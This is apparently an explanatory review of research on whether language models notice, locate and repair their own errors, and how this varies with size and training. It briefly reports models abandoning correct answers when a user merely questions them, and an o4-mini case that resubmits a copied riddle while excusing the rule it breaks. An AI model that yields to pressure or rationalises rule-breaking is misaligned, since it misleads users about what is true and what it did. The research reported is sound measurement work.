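# Self-repair and reflection in language models: when these abilities appear with scale and when they do not

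## What counts as self-repair and as reflection

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each token from the text before it. Self-repair occurs when a model replaces its own wrong output with a right one. Reflection is text in which a model examines earlier output, whether or not the examination is correct or changes anything. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. Some models do both well and others hardly at all, and people have wondered since at least 2023 whether size explains the difference.

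In March of that year the AI researcher Eric Jang asked three chatbots to write a poem that does not rhyme. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude each wrote a poem that rhymed. He then asked each chatbot whether its poem met the assignment. GPT-4 apologised, acknowledged the rhymes and wrote a better poem, though it rhymed again towards the end. GPT-3.5 replied that its poem had no rhyme scheme. Claude listed the absence of rhyming words as one of its poem's features.

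Jang also tried a variant of the classic puzzle about ferrying a cabbage, a goat and a lion across a river, one at a time. In this version the lion can't be left alone with either of the other two, so it has to cross first. GPT-4's solution took the goat first. When Jang asked about the solution, GPT-4 replied that it had confused the puzzle with the classic one, but its new plan also started with the goat. GPT-4 also failed to correct a multiplication error. It gave 4,114,576,045 as the product of 53,467 and 76,935, which is actually 4,113,483,645. When questioned, it replied that its answer was wrong and gave 4,112,858,045, which is also incorrect.

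Jang called these examples anecdotes and said that the idea needed far more measurement, which was fair, since he had one poem per model. He also asked GPT-4 the same question about products of small numbers that it had got right, and it kept its answers. Without this check, the apologies would be weak evidence that a model can recognize its mistakes, because a model that changes its answer whenever it is questioned will also do so when it is wrong. *Are You Sure?* (2023) reported that models perform worse after a user challenges their answers.

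### The steps of self-repair

GPT-4 could tell that its river crossing was wrong and still not produce a right one, so at least two abilities are in play. It helps to separate four steps: noticing that there is an error, locating it, revising the answer, and deciding whether the revision should replace the original. (Verbs like "notice" and "decide" are shorthand for output. A model has noticed an error if it labels a wrong answer wrong.)

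Researchers divide the process in slightly different ways. In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a first response, then feedback, then refinement, and note that some systems rewrite the response without feedback. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) splits the feedback stage into verifying an answer and finding the step that went wrong.

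The split matters because a model can be good at one part and bad at the other. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, found the reverse of Jang's pattern. They collected step-by-step solutions from PaLM 2, a Google model, and had people mark the first wrong step in most of them. GPT-4, the best of the five models they tested, identified that step, or correctly reported that there was none, only 53% of the time. But when they told PaLM 2 where its error was and had it rewrite that step, many of its wrong answers became correct. On a task about keeping track of objects as people swap them, 44% did, compared with 20% when it restarted from a random step. These are old models, and finding the wrong step has since proved easier under some conditions. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* reports that having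 a model reason in separate, clearly bounded steps improves its ability to find its own errors, more so in larger models.

A model can correct a wrong answer without detecting that it is wrong. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave older models 500 of the harder problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, and then tested separately whether they could detect and correct their wrong answers. Claude 3 Haiku flagged only 15 of its 148 wrong answers, but it corrected 43 of them when the prompt told it to check its solution and fix any errors. GPT-3.5 flagged 137 of its 168 wrong answers but corrected only 45. The study is small and has a single author, but the gap is too big to be noise. The most likely explanation is that Claude 3 Haiku was solving the problems again from scratch and sometimes succeeded on the second try. A proper test of self-repair therefore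 needs a resampling baseline, which is the success rate from drawing fresh answers with the same amount of compute and no repair.

Deciding whether to keep a revision is the easiest step to forget. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) treats this decision as a separate step and shows that it can determine the result. OLMo-3-7B, an open model, got 533 of 1,319 GSM8K problems right both before and after revision, because a rule kept the old answer unless the model's output explicitly called for a change. The old answer stayed in 1,301 cases. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite failure. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave one-word clues in the word game Codenames and then reconsidered them. It changed the clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

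### Four rates

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, then reviews all 100 answers and revises the ones it flags as wrong. We can describe the result with four numbers.

| Rate | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Share of wrong answers that the model flags as wrong | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| False-alarm rate | Share of right answers that the model flags as wrong | 6 of 60 (10%) |
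| Repair rate | Share of flagged wrong answers that become right after revision | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Damage rate | Share of flagged right answers that become wrong after revision | 3 of 6 (50%) |

The model gains 8 answers and loses 3, so it ends with 65. In general:

change in right answers = (wrong answers × hit rate × repair rate) − (right answers × false-alarm rate × damage rate)

Suppose a model with the same four rates starts with 95 right answers. It flags half of its 5 wrong answers and repairs 40% of those, for a gain of 1. It also flags about 10 of its 95 right answers and ruins half of them, so it ends at about 91. Its self-repair is no worse than before, but it has more right answers to ruin and fewer wrong ones to repair. Tyen and colleagues calculated the same effect from their results on the object-tracking task, where their procedure would raise a model's accuracy from 50%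 to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. Because larger models usually start with more right answers, a study that reports only the net change can make a larger model look worse at self-repair than a smaller one with identical rates.

Few studies report all four. Zhang gives the share of initially wrong answers that become right and the share of initially right answers that become wrong, so each figure combines flagging with revising. On GSM8K, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B repaired 381 of 1,089 wrong answers (35%) and damaged 44 of 230 right ones. A model could reach the same recovery rate by flagging every wrong answer and repairing 35% of them, or by flagging half and repairing 70%. Li looked only at wrong answers, of which GPT-3.5 flagged 137 out of 168. Without a false-alarm rate, this result doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 can tell wrong answers from right ones, since a model that called every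 answer wrong would have flagged all 168.

A model can correct itself often without improving much. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) compared several training methods on mathematics problems and found that some produced high rates of self-correction but poor final accuracy. The paper's own method produced less frequent correction and higher accuracy.

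### Kinds of test

Much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from differences in what the experimenters did to the model, including whose error it had to correct. Waiting for a model to make mistakes is slow, and each model makes different ones, so experimenters often plant an error in the text that the model must continue. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted the same error (say, the claim that 1 + 1 is 3) either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. Across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning, the rate of reaching the right answer was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own reply. Because the error was the same in both conditions, a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

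But a planted error may be one that the model would never make. When Tsui took errors that models had made and not corrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The models may well lack the knowledge to catch the rest. So although results with planted errors are good evidence about whether an ability exists, they are poor evidence about how often it will help in ordinary use.

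Self-repair can also be either prompted or spontaneous. Jang prompted his chatbots to review their work. Self-repair is spontaneous when a model changes course in the middle of an answer without being asked. Several researchers use a method between the two, adding the single word "Wait" after the faulty text and letting the model continue. Tsui found that this shrank the gap between the two conditions by 89.3% without any training. The word adds no facts about the problem, but it pushes the model towards doubt, and an experimenter who adds it only after errors can't learn how often it would make a model abandon a right answer.

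Results also depend heavily on what outside information the model receives. In unaided revision, it must judge for itself whether its answer is correct. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) called this "intrinsic self-correction" in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* and showed that much of the earlier success had relied on outside help. Earlier experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so revision could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with this help, but fell to 74.7% after two rounds of revision without it.

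The "cannot" in that title has proved too strong for newer models on some tasks. Stav and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check. Revising its answers without help raised its score from 75.6% to 93.6%. On difficult multiple-choice questions, revision barely changed the model's score, which went from 35.0% to 34.5%.

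Outside feedback, such as a failed test, an error message or a human comment, is legitimate when it would be available in real use, but experiments that use it don't test whether a model can correct itself unaided. Help can also be less obvious. Kamoi and colleagues call a comparison unfair if the model may use a search engine for the second answer but not for the first. A better-worded second prompt also gives the second answer an unfair advantage. Huang and colleagues re-examined a writing task on which self-correction had seemed to work well. When they moved the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first try, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

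The last difference is between explicit and implicit reflection. Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) calls reflection explicit when the model's words identify a mistake in the earlier reasoning, and infers implicit reflection whenever a model reaches the right answer after faulty reasoning without remarking on the fault. Explicit reflection can accompany a wrong answer, as it did with GPT-4's multiplication, but implicit reflection by definition requires a right one. The inference seems too generous, because a model that ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem afresh would be credited with reflecting on it. Claude 3 Haiku's 43 repairs suggest that this is a real possibility. If reflection means text that examines earlier output, only the explicit kind qualifies, since the implicit kind is a corrected answer with an unobserved cause.

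"Self-repair" has an unrelated meaning in research on the internals of neural networks, where later components compensate after researchers disable an earlier one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) use the word this way in *The Hydra Effect*, as do Rushing and Nanda (2024) in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*.

### Size, training and generation

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A small open model might have 7 billion, and a large one hundreds of billions or more. In pretraining, the developer adjusts these numbers over trillions of tokens of text so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation.

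After pretraining, developers may train a model on examples to imitate, which can include worked solutions where earlier steps are checked and revised. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The reward might be for pleasing a human judge or for reaching a correct final answer. Developers can also train a model specifically to correct itself. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, puts this training in a separate category from both unaided revision and revision with outside resources.

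Scale can mean the number of parameters or the amount of training computation, and one can change without the other. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* uses the common estimate that pretraining computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²³ operations. Training it on twice as many tokens doubles the computation without changing the model's size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as Gopher, also from DeepMind, but used about as much training computation.

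Comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 can't give us either measure. OpenAI has not disclosed how many parameters either model has, as Tyen and colleagues note, though they think GPT-4 is probably the larger. More importantly, the two belong to different generations. Developers usually change the training data, the later training and much else along with the size when they release a new model, and any of these changes might explain why one chatbot acknowledges a rhyme and another doesn't. Jang himself suggested that the ability appears at some combination of model size and data quality, or else that OpenAI had an undisclosed trick in training or use. Isolating the effect of size requires models that differ in little else. The nearest available is a family such as OLMo-2, whose developers published versions with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, along with snapshots from partway through pretraining.

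Jang called what he saw "emergent". Wei and colleagues define an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They add that the size at which an ability appears can fall with better training data. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) surveys a dispute over whether an ability should count as emergent if it seems to jump under pass-or-fail scoring but rises smoothly under a finer measure. Even setting that dispute aside, Jang's poems can't settle whether self-repair fits the definition, because they show a difference between two products that may have nothing to do with size.

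## Noticing an error: how criticism of one's own answers changes with model size

To test whether a model can notice errors, researchers need answers they already know to be right or wrong. The model labels each answer right or wrong, writes a criticism of it, or names the first wrong step, but doesn't have to fix anything. A program can score labels and step numbers against the known ones, but a written criticism needs a reader who can decide whether it describes a real flaw.

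### Why overall accuracy misleads

A model that flags most of its own errors can judge its answers less accurately overall than one that flags none. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and then judge their own answers. The first labels every answer right, so 90% of its judgements are correct even though its hit rate is zero. The second has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flags 70 of its 100 wrong answers and 90 of its 900 right ones, so 880 of its judgements, or 88%, are correct.

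The model's flags are also less useful than its hit rate suggests, because 90 of the 160 are false alarms. If it answered 990 questions correctly and its hit rate and false-alarm rate stayed the same, it would flag 7 wrong answers and 99 right ones. A model that makes fewer errors therefore needs a lower false-alarm rate for its flags to stay equally useful.

When most answers in a test set are wrong, a model can score well by calling every answer wrong. In the solutions that Tyen and colleagues gave to their models, 85% of the final answers were wrong, so this strategy would score 78 out of 100 on their measure, which balances missed errors against false alarms. GPT-4 scored above 78 in ten of fifteen combinations of task and prompt, while PaLM 2 did so in only one, with 78.3.

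A model can also give a probability instead of a label. In Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), models proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted, meaning that about 70% of the answers they rated 70% likely were right. Estimates for open-ended answers also improved with scale, and improved further when the model saw several of its own attempts before judging one.

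Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model can find its errors. A model that is right 60% of the time and rates every answer 60% likely to be right is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Anthropic's researchers also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they could answer a question. This ability partly carried over to new tasks, but the predictions were less well calibrated there. Self-estimates can also depend on wording. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives an example in which a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous coal, but said it didn't know when the same question followed the words "Do you know the answer?"

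### Larger models as their own critics

In an early study of self-criticism, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used a task with no single right answer: summarising one aspect of a short text, such as a story's setting. Paid labellers wrote summaries and criticised ones that models had written. The researchers then trained five OpenAI models to do both. In one example, the summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

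The five models differed in their pretraining data, so the researchers ranked them by loss rather than by number of parameters. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the labellers' text after training. It correlated closely with the number of parameters among the models they could compare directly. Still, "larger" in this study means something closer to "more capable", so we can't infer from its results how many parameters self-criticism needs.

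Larger models wrote better summaries, which made self-criticism harder. Labellers found flaws in more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries but in fewer than 70% of the best models', and the remaining flaws were harder to point out. Even so, larger models wrote helpful criticisms of their own summaries more often than smaller models did of theirs, because their ability to find flaws improved faster than the flaws became harder to find.

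Labellers judged which criticisms were helpful, and they might have been too easily persuaded by fluent ones. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw and record the flaw. Other labellers then looked for problems, with or without criticisms from the best model. They found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's criticisms and 27% without them, so at least some of the criticisms identified real errors.

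There are reasons to be cautious about this trend. The models had to criticize even a perfect summary, so the main result resembles a hit rate reported without a false-alarm rate. The pattern was less clear on four artificial tasks with exact answers, including adding six-digit numbers and putting words in alphabetical order. Saunders and colleagues said they had no strong reason to think the improvement with scale was fundamental.

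They also compared what a model can generate, judge and explain, using an ingenious method that puts all three on the same scale:

- For generation, they measured the average quality of the model's answers.
- For judgement, they drew two answers to each question and kept the one that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw.
- For explanation, they had the model criticise both answers, and a person checked the criticisms and kept the answer with the less serious valid complaint.

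If judging is easier than generating, the answers a model judges best should be better than average. They usually were, except on tasks that the models couldn't do at all. On summaries, selection by judgement gave better answers than selection by criticism, even though a person helped with the criticisms. This gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. On addition and multiple-choice reading questions, selection by criticism did better.

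One reading is that the models could detect flaws in summaries that they couldn't describe, and that scale didn't help them describe more. But Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might instead recognise the writing style of a labeller whose summaries tend to attract criticism, and so rate a summary correctly without having found anything wrong with it. This is a good reason to ask the model where the error is, as well as whether there is one.

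In the same study, models then rewrote their summaries. The larger models improved theirs, while the smallest showed little or no gain. However, generating new summaries and keeping the one the model rated best worked about as well for roughly the same computation. The larger models' criticisms contained useful information, but this result makes it doubtful that criticising and rewriting was the best way to use it.

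### The size at which judgement beats chance

*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) soon offered a more direct test of Jang's suggestion that self-criticism might be emergent. Its benchmark, CriticBench, draws on the GSM8K word problems, a set of programming problems, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. PaLM 2 models of five sizes produced 780,000 candidate answers, of which the researchers kept about 3,000. They selected one right and one wrong answer per question, so that guessing would score about 50%. They chose wrong answers that looked convincing and questions that the models found moderately difficult. The model under test analysed each answer and then gave a verdict, and only the verdict was scored.

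Small and medium-sized models from the PaLM 2, LLaMA and Llama 2 families performed at about chance level. Only PaLM 2-L, the largest PaLM 2 model tested, did clearly better on the word problems and TruthfulQA. On code, even PaLM 2-L reached just 54%, which is unsurprising because it had to judge the programs without running them.

Luo and colleagues took this as support for Jang's idea. I would draw the narrower conclusion that only the largest model noticed the kind of errors they had selected. They had deliberately removed obvious mistakes, and a smaller model might beat chance on a test that included them. Their own results suggest this, because large models were generally good at judging answers from small models, whose errors tend to be easier to see. The size at which judgement rises above chance therefore depends partly on whose answers the model is judging.

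This also helps explain why models find it harder to criticise their own answers than those of a weaker model. The errors a capable model still makes are mostly on questions it finds hard to answer, and its answers to those questions are usually hard for it to judge as well. Luo and colleagues found that models judged answers less accurately on the questions where their own attempts disagreed most.

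Self-criticism improved with size on the word problems but stayed near chance on TruthfulQA for every size of PaLM 2. Luo and colleagues suggest that wrong answers to word problems mostly come from slips in reasoning or arithmetic, which a model can catch when it checks its answer, whereas wrong answers on TruthfulQA come from false beliefs that also affect the check. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the results. If it is right, a larger model won't be better at noticing an error when it has the same misconception as the smaller one.

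Noticing an error can be useful even if the model never revises its answer. Luo and colleagues drew 64 answers to each GSM8K question, discarded those that the model judged wrong when it seemed unsure, and took the most common answer among the rest. Compared with a vote among all 64, this raised PaLM 2's score from 91.3% to 92.7% and GPT-4's from 95.8% to 96.2%. The gains were small, but the scores were already too high to rise much further.

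Comparisons within a family of models give a better idea of the effect of size. In *CriticEval*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had open models score other models' answers on nine tasks, including translation, summarising, mathematics and code. They measured how well these scores agreed with human ratings, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none.

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
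|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −8 (7 billion parameters) | 14 (14 billion) | 43 (72 billion) |
| Llama 2 | 21 (7 billion) | 31 (13 billion) | 33 (70 billion) |
| InternLM2 | 49 (7 billion) | – | 59 (20 billion) |

Agreement rises with size in every family, although it is statistically indistinguishable from zero for the two smaller Qwen models. But the smallest InternLM2 model did better than Qwen and Llama 2 models ten times its size. Any minimum number of parameters for judging answers would have to differ greatly between families, so training must matter a great deal. Lan and colleagues also confirmed that better answers are harder to criticise. Their test uses other models' answers, though, so it doesn't measure how well any of these models would judge its own.

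### Finding the error and fixing it

Knowing only whether an answer is right or wrong is little help in repairing it. In Tyen and colleagues' test of locating errors, GPT-4 scored 53%, while PaLM 2's best overall score was 25% and GPT-3.5's was 15%. The tasks included sorting words alphabetically, and people without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the errors were.

Size explains these scores poorly. Tyen and colleagues considered both GPT-4 and the version of PaLM 2 they tested to be among the largest models, yet GPT-4 scored twice as high. PaLM 2 may have been at a disadvantage because it had also written the solutions. They then trained a much smaller version of PaLM 2 to find errors, each time leaving out the task on which they would test it. It beat the larger version, which had only seen a few examples in its prompt, on four of the five tasks. On object tracking, for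 example, it identified the error's location correctly 38% of the time, compared with 18% for the larger version.

Checking each step separately helped to locate errors but caused more false alarms on flawless solutions, probably because every step adds another chance of a false alarm. If a model wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, and these mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one step in about 40% of flawless ten-step solutions. Long solutions therefore need a much lower false-alarm rate per step than short ones to keep the overall rate the same.

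Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the location of the error and up to eight tries at producing a different step. For all five tasks, the table shows the share of wrong answers that became right, both with the true location and with a random one.

| Task | Correct location | Random location |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 24% | 12% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 44% | 20% |
| Logical deduction | 37% | 22% |
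| Arithmetic | 18% | 11% |
| Closing brackets in order | 18% | 5% |

Giving PaLM 2 the correct location of an error always helped, which is good evidence that finding the error was a serious obstacle. The results with random locations show that some of the improvement came from simply trying again. Most wrong answers stayed wrong even when PaLM 2 had the exact location, so "can correct them" in the paper's title somewhat overstates the result. The procedure also made up to 11% of the originally correct answers wrong, though most tasks had only about 45 such answers.

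Tyen and colleagues simulated error-finders of varying accuracy to estimate how well a model would have to find its own errors to replace the human labels. On most tasks, once the error-finder named the correct step about 60 to 70% of the time, the share of wrong answers corrected exceeded the share of right answers made wrong. None of the models they tested reached that accuracy overall.

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models still struggled to identify the first faulty step in wrong solutions to mathematics problems, even when given a correct solution. Not knowing the answer therefore can't fully explain the difficulty. A student's solution may take a different route from the reference solution, so finding the error requires following the student's reasoning as well as comparing the final numbers.

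### The same error in someone else's text

Tsui put a number on how much worse models do when a planted error is in their own reply instead of the user's message:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate when the error is in the model's own reply ÷ success rate when it is in the user's message)

A value of 0 means the model does equally well in both cases, and 1 means it never recovers from the error in its own reply. Success means reaching the right final answer, so the model must both notice the error and fix it.

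Tsui's results on object tracking show how little size can help. The figures below are success rates with the same planted errors.

| Model | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 97% | 95% |

The larger Llama model was far better than the smaller one at correcting the user but hardly better at correcting itself. The last model in the table, which corrected itself almost every time, is the same 70-billion-parameter Llama after DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained it further on reasoning traces. Its size was unchanged, so something about the training must have made the difference. Size helped more on some other tasks. On logical deduction, the success rate on the model's own errors rose from 14% for the small Llama to 37% for the large one.

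Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison because the same model can answer with or without a long stretch of reasoning first. Averaged over Tsui's three main sets of problems, the 32-billion-parameter version recovered from errors in its own reply 4.5% of the time without reasoning and 89.4% with it. Commercial models also had trouble correcting their own errors. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 solved 97% of word problems when the error was in the user's message, but 66% when it was in its own reply.

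Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Developers usually teach models to follow instructions by showing them polished answers, and in several such datasets the typical answer contains no words like "Wait" or "However". The typical example contains 30 such words in one large collection of reasoning traces and 170 in another. To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on only 5,306 reasoning traces, and the blind spot shrank by 76%. Part of the reduction came from the model getting worse at correcting the user's errors. On word problems, its success rate on those errors fell from 65% to 56%. But its success rate on its own errors rose from 2% to 36%, so most of the change was a real improvement.

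Tsui measured the average difference in Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity between when an error was in its own reply and when it was in the user's message. Subtracting this difference while the model processed its own error raised its success rate on word problems from 2% to 26%, whereas a random change of the same strength had no effect. The model evidently already had some of the ability to correct its own replies, at least when the errors were planted.

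### When noticing isn't enough

Unlike mathematics problems, many tasks have rules but no definite answer against which a model can check its work. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, tested whether reflection helps with such tasks. They had eight models write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test in which each question has an obvious but wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. Each new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it couldn't copy an existing item.

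Three language models checked each question against the rules. For every failure, the original model wrote an explanation and advice for itself, then tried again. The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. But 85% of the second attempts that failed broke the same kind of rule as the first attempt. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that chance alone would give 75%, because a few kinds of failure were very common. The models were therefore somewhat more likely to repeat a kind of mistake than if the second failure had been unrelated to the first.

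In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini considered a riddle about lily pads that double in area every day. It wrongly wrote that the riddle wasn't part of the test and submitted it. After the riddle failed, the model gave the same justification and submitted it again. Both times, its reasoning mentioned the rule against copying, so it probably didn't misunderstand the instructions.

The five models marketed as reasoning models improved no more than the other three, although with only eight sessions per model the study could have missed a modest difference. The paper's results for individual models give both groups an average improvement of about 22 percentage points. A separate analysis in the paper gives smaller improvements, 4 points for the reasoning models and 11 for the others, and it isn't clear why the figures differ so much.

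This result may be compatible with Tsui's, where reasoning made such a difference, because the experiments test different steps. Tsui's models had to notice an error by themselves and could confirm the right answer by working it out. In the question-writing task, outside judges had already identified the failure, but the models still failed to turn it into a new question that obeyed the rules. The judges agreed only moderately with human reviewers, and all eight models now have successors, so the exact rates are of limited use for predicting how current models behave.

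Weatherhead and colleagues also tried giving the models no advice and telling them only to replace the failed questions. This worked about as well as having them follow their own keywords or step-by-step instructions, which is the best evidence that the models made little use of their own criticism. A written explanation of the failure did better, but only by about one extra valid question, and for six of the eight models the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

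## Revising an answer with no outside check: when repairs exceed damage

When a model revises its answers without outside feedback, nothing stops it from replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Dividing the earlier formula for the change in right answers by the number of questions gives the change in accuracy:

change in accuracy = (1 − initial accuracy) × hit rate × repair rate − initial accuracy × false-alarm rate × damage rate

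The first product is the share of questions on which the model repairs a wrong answer, and the second is the share on which it changes a right answer to a wrong one. The formula assumes the model leaves unflagged answers unchanged. The table applies the formula to three invented models of increasing size.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial accuracy | 40% | 70% | 95% |
| Hit rate | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
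| Repair rate | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Damage rate | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Points gained from repairs | 6.0 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Points lost to damage | 9.6 | 3.5 | 4.75 |
| Change in accuracy | −3.6 | +5.5 | −3.25 |

The small model flags 40% of its right answers and only 50% of its wrong ones, and it seldom repairs what it flags. The medium model does better on every rate, so its accuracy rises. The large model has the same rates as the medium one but starts with so few wrong answers that it damages more answers than it repairs. Someone who looked only at the last row would conclude that self-repair appears with size and then vanishes.

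Gains and losses cancel when the initial accuracy equals a break-even value:

break-even accuracy = (hit rate × repair rate) ÷ (hit rate × repair rate + false-alarm rate × damage rate)

This comes to 29% for the small model and 86% for the other two. Starting from 95%, the large model would gain from revision only if it cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 3% and kept its other rates the same.

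Repair and damage rates also depend on the type of question. On a true-or-false question, changing a wrong answer always repairs it, even if the model hasn't identified the error. On an open question, most changes to a wrong answer produce another wrong answer, while almost any change to a right answer makes it wrong. A model could therefore have quite different repair and damage rates on two tests even if it reasons equally well on both.

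### How correct answers produced the early gains

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They used the GSM8K word problems, five-option questions about everyday knowledge from CommonSenseQA, and HotpotQA questions that require combining several facts. The model answered, wrote feedback on its answer and answered again with the feedback in view, for up to two rounds. In one condition, which copied earlier studies, the experimenters stopped as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model got no information about whether its answer was right.

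| Model and task | First answer | Stopping when right | One unaided round | Two unaided rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |
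| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5% | – | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | – | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 62.0% | – | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2, CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | – | 37.5% | 36.5% |

If revision stops as soon as the answer is right, it can't do damage, so very little ability is needed to produce a large gain. GPT-3.5 went from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA this way. Guessing at random among the options not yet tried would repair half of the wrong answers within two rounds, which would raise the score to 87.9%.

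Without the correct answers, no model scored higher after either round of revision than it had at first. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 74.7% of the GSM8K problems, and when it changed one, it more often made a right answer wrong than corrected a wrong one. Huang and colleagues explain its collapse on CommonSenseQA by noting that the wrong options in that test often look somewhat relevant, so a prompt that casts doubt on the first choice can easily push the model to another.

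The two GPT-4 models kept more of their answers than GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did, but this is not clear evidence of a benefit from scale, because GPT-4 lost 6.5 points on GSM8K and GPT-3.5 lost only 1.2. GPT-4 started with 95.5% of its answers right and could have gained at most 4.5 points, so even a low rate of damage would outweigh its repairs. The smaller differences in the table deserve little weight because every model except GPT-3.5 was tested on only 200 questions per task, or 100 for HotpotQA. GPT-4-Turbo's final loss of 1.5 points on GSM8K amounts to three questions.

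Self-correction also requires generating extra responses, and a simple vote can make better use of them. Huang and colleagues tested a debate method, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers, against a majority vote among independently generated answers. With nine responses per problem, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and voting scored 88.2%. Both improved on a single answer, which scored 76.7%.

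Huang and colleagues also offer an intuitive explanation for the losses. If the first prompt is good, they argue, the first answer is already the best the model can give, and a request for feedback only adds text that may distract it. This explanation is too broad, because it would rule out improvement on any task. A model can be more likely to recognise a right answer than to produce one. Stav and colleagues found this with logical formulas, which are easy to check and where unaided revision gained 18 points.

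### Neutral prompts and zero temperature

The usual objection to these results is that the prompts were unfair. One prompt told the model to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) compared the set of prompts that asked for problems with two others. The second set asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect. The third avoided both words and told the model to verify whether its response was the most appropriate one, then answer the original question based on everything so far.

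They also set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to the verdict that its answer is right and 20% to the verdict that it is wrong. It will reject the answer one time in five at a temperature of 1, about one time in seventeen at 0.5, and never at zero. Zero temperature therefore prevents false alarms caused by chance alone, but it can't help when the most probable verdict is mistaken.

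The table gives accuracy over all the questions in six sets, including GSM8K, CommonSenseQA and HotpotQA.

| Model | First answer | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 73.5% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.1% | 80.5% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 55.2% | 56.0% | 55.8% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 73.8% | 62.1% | 71.8% | 74.8% |

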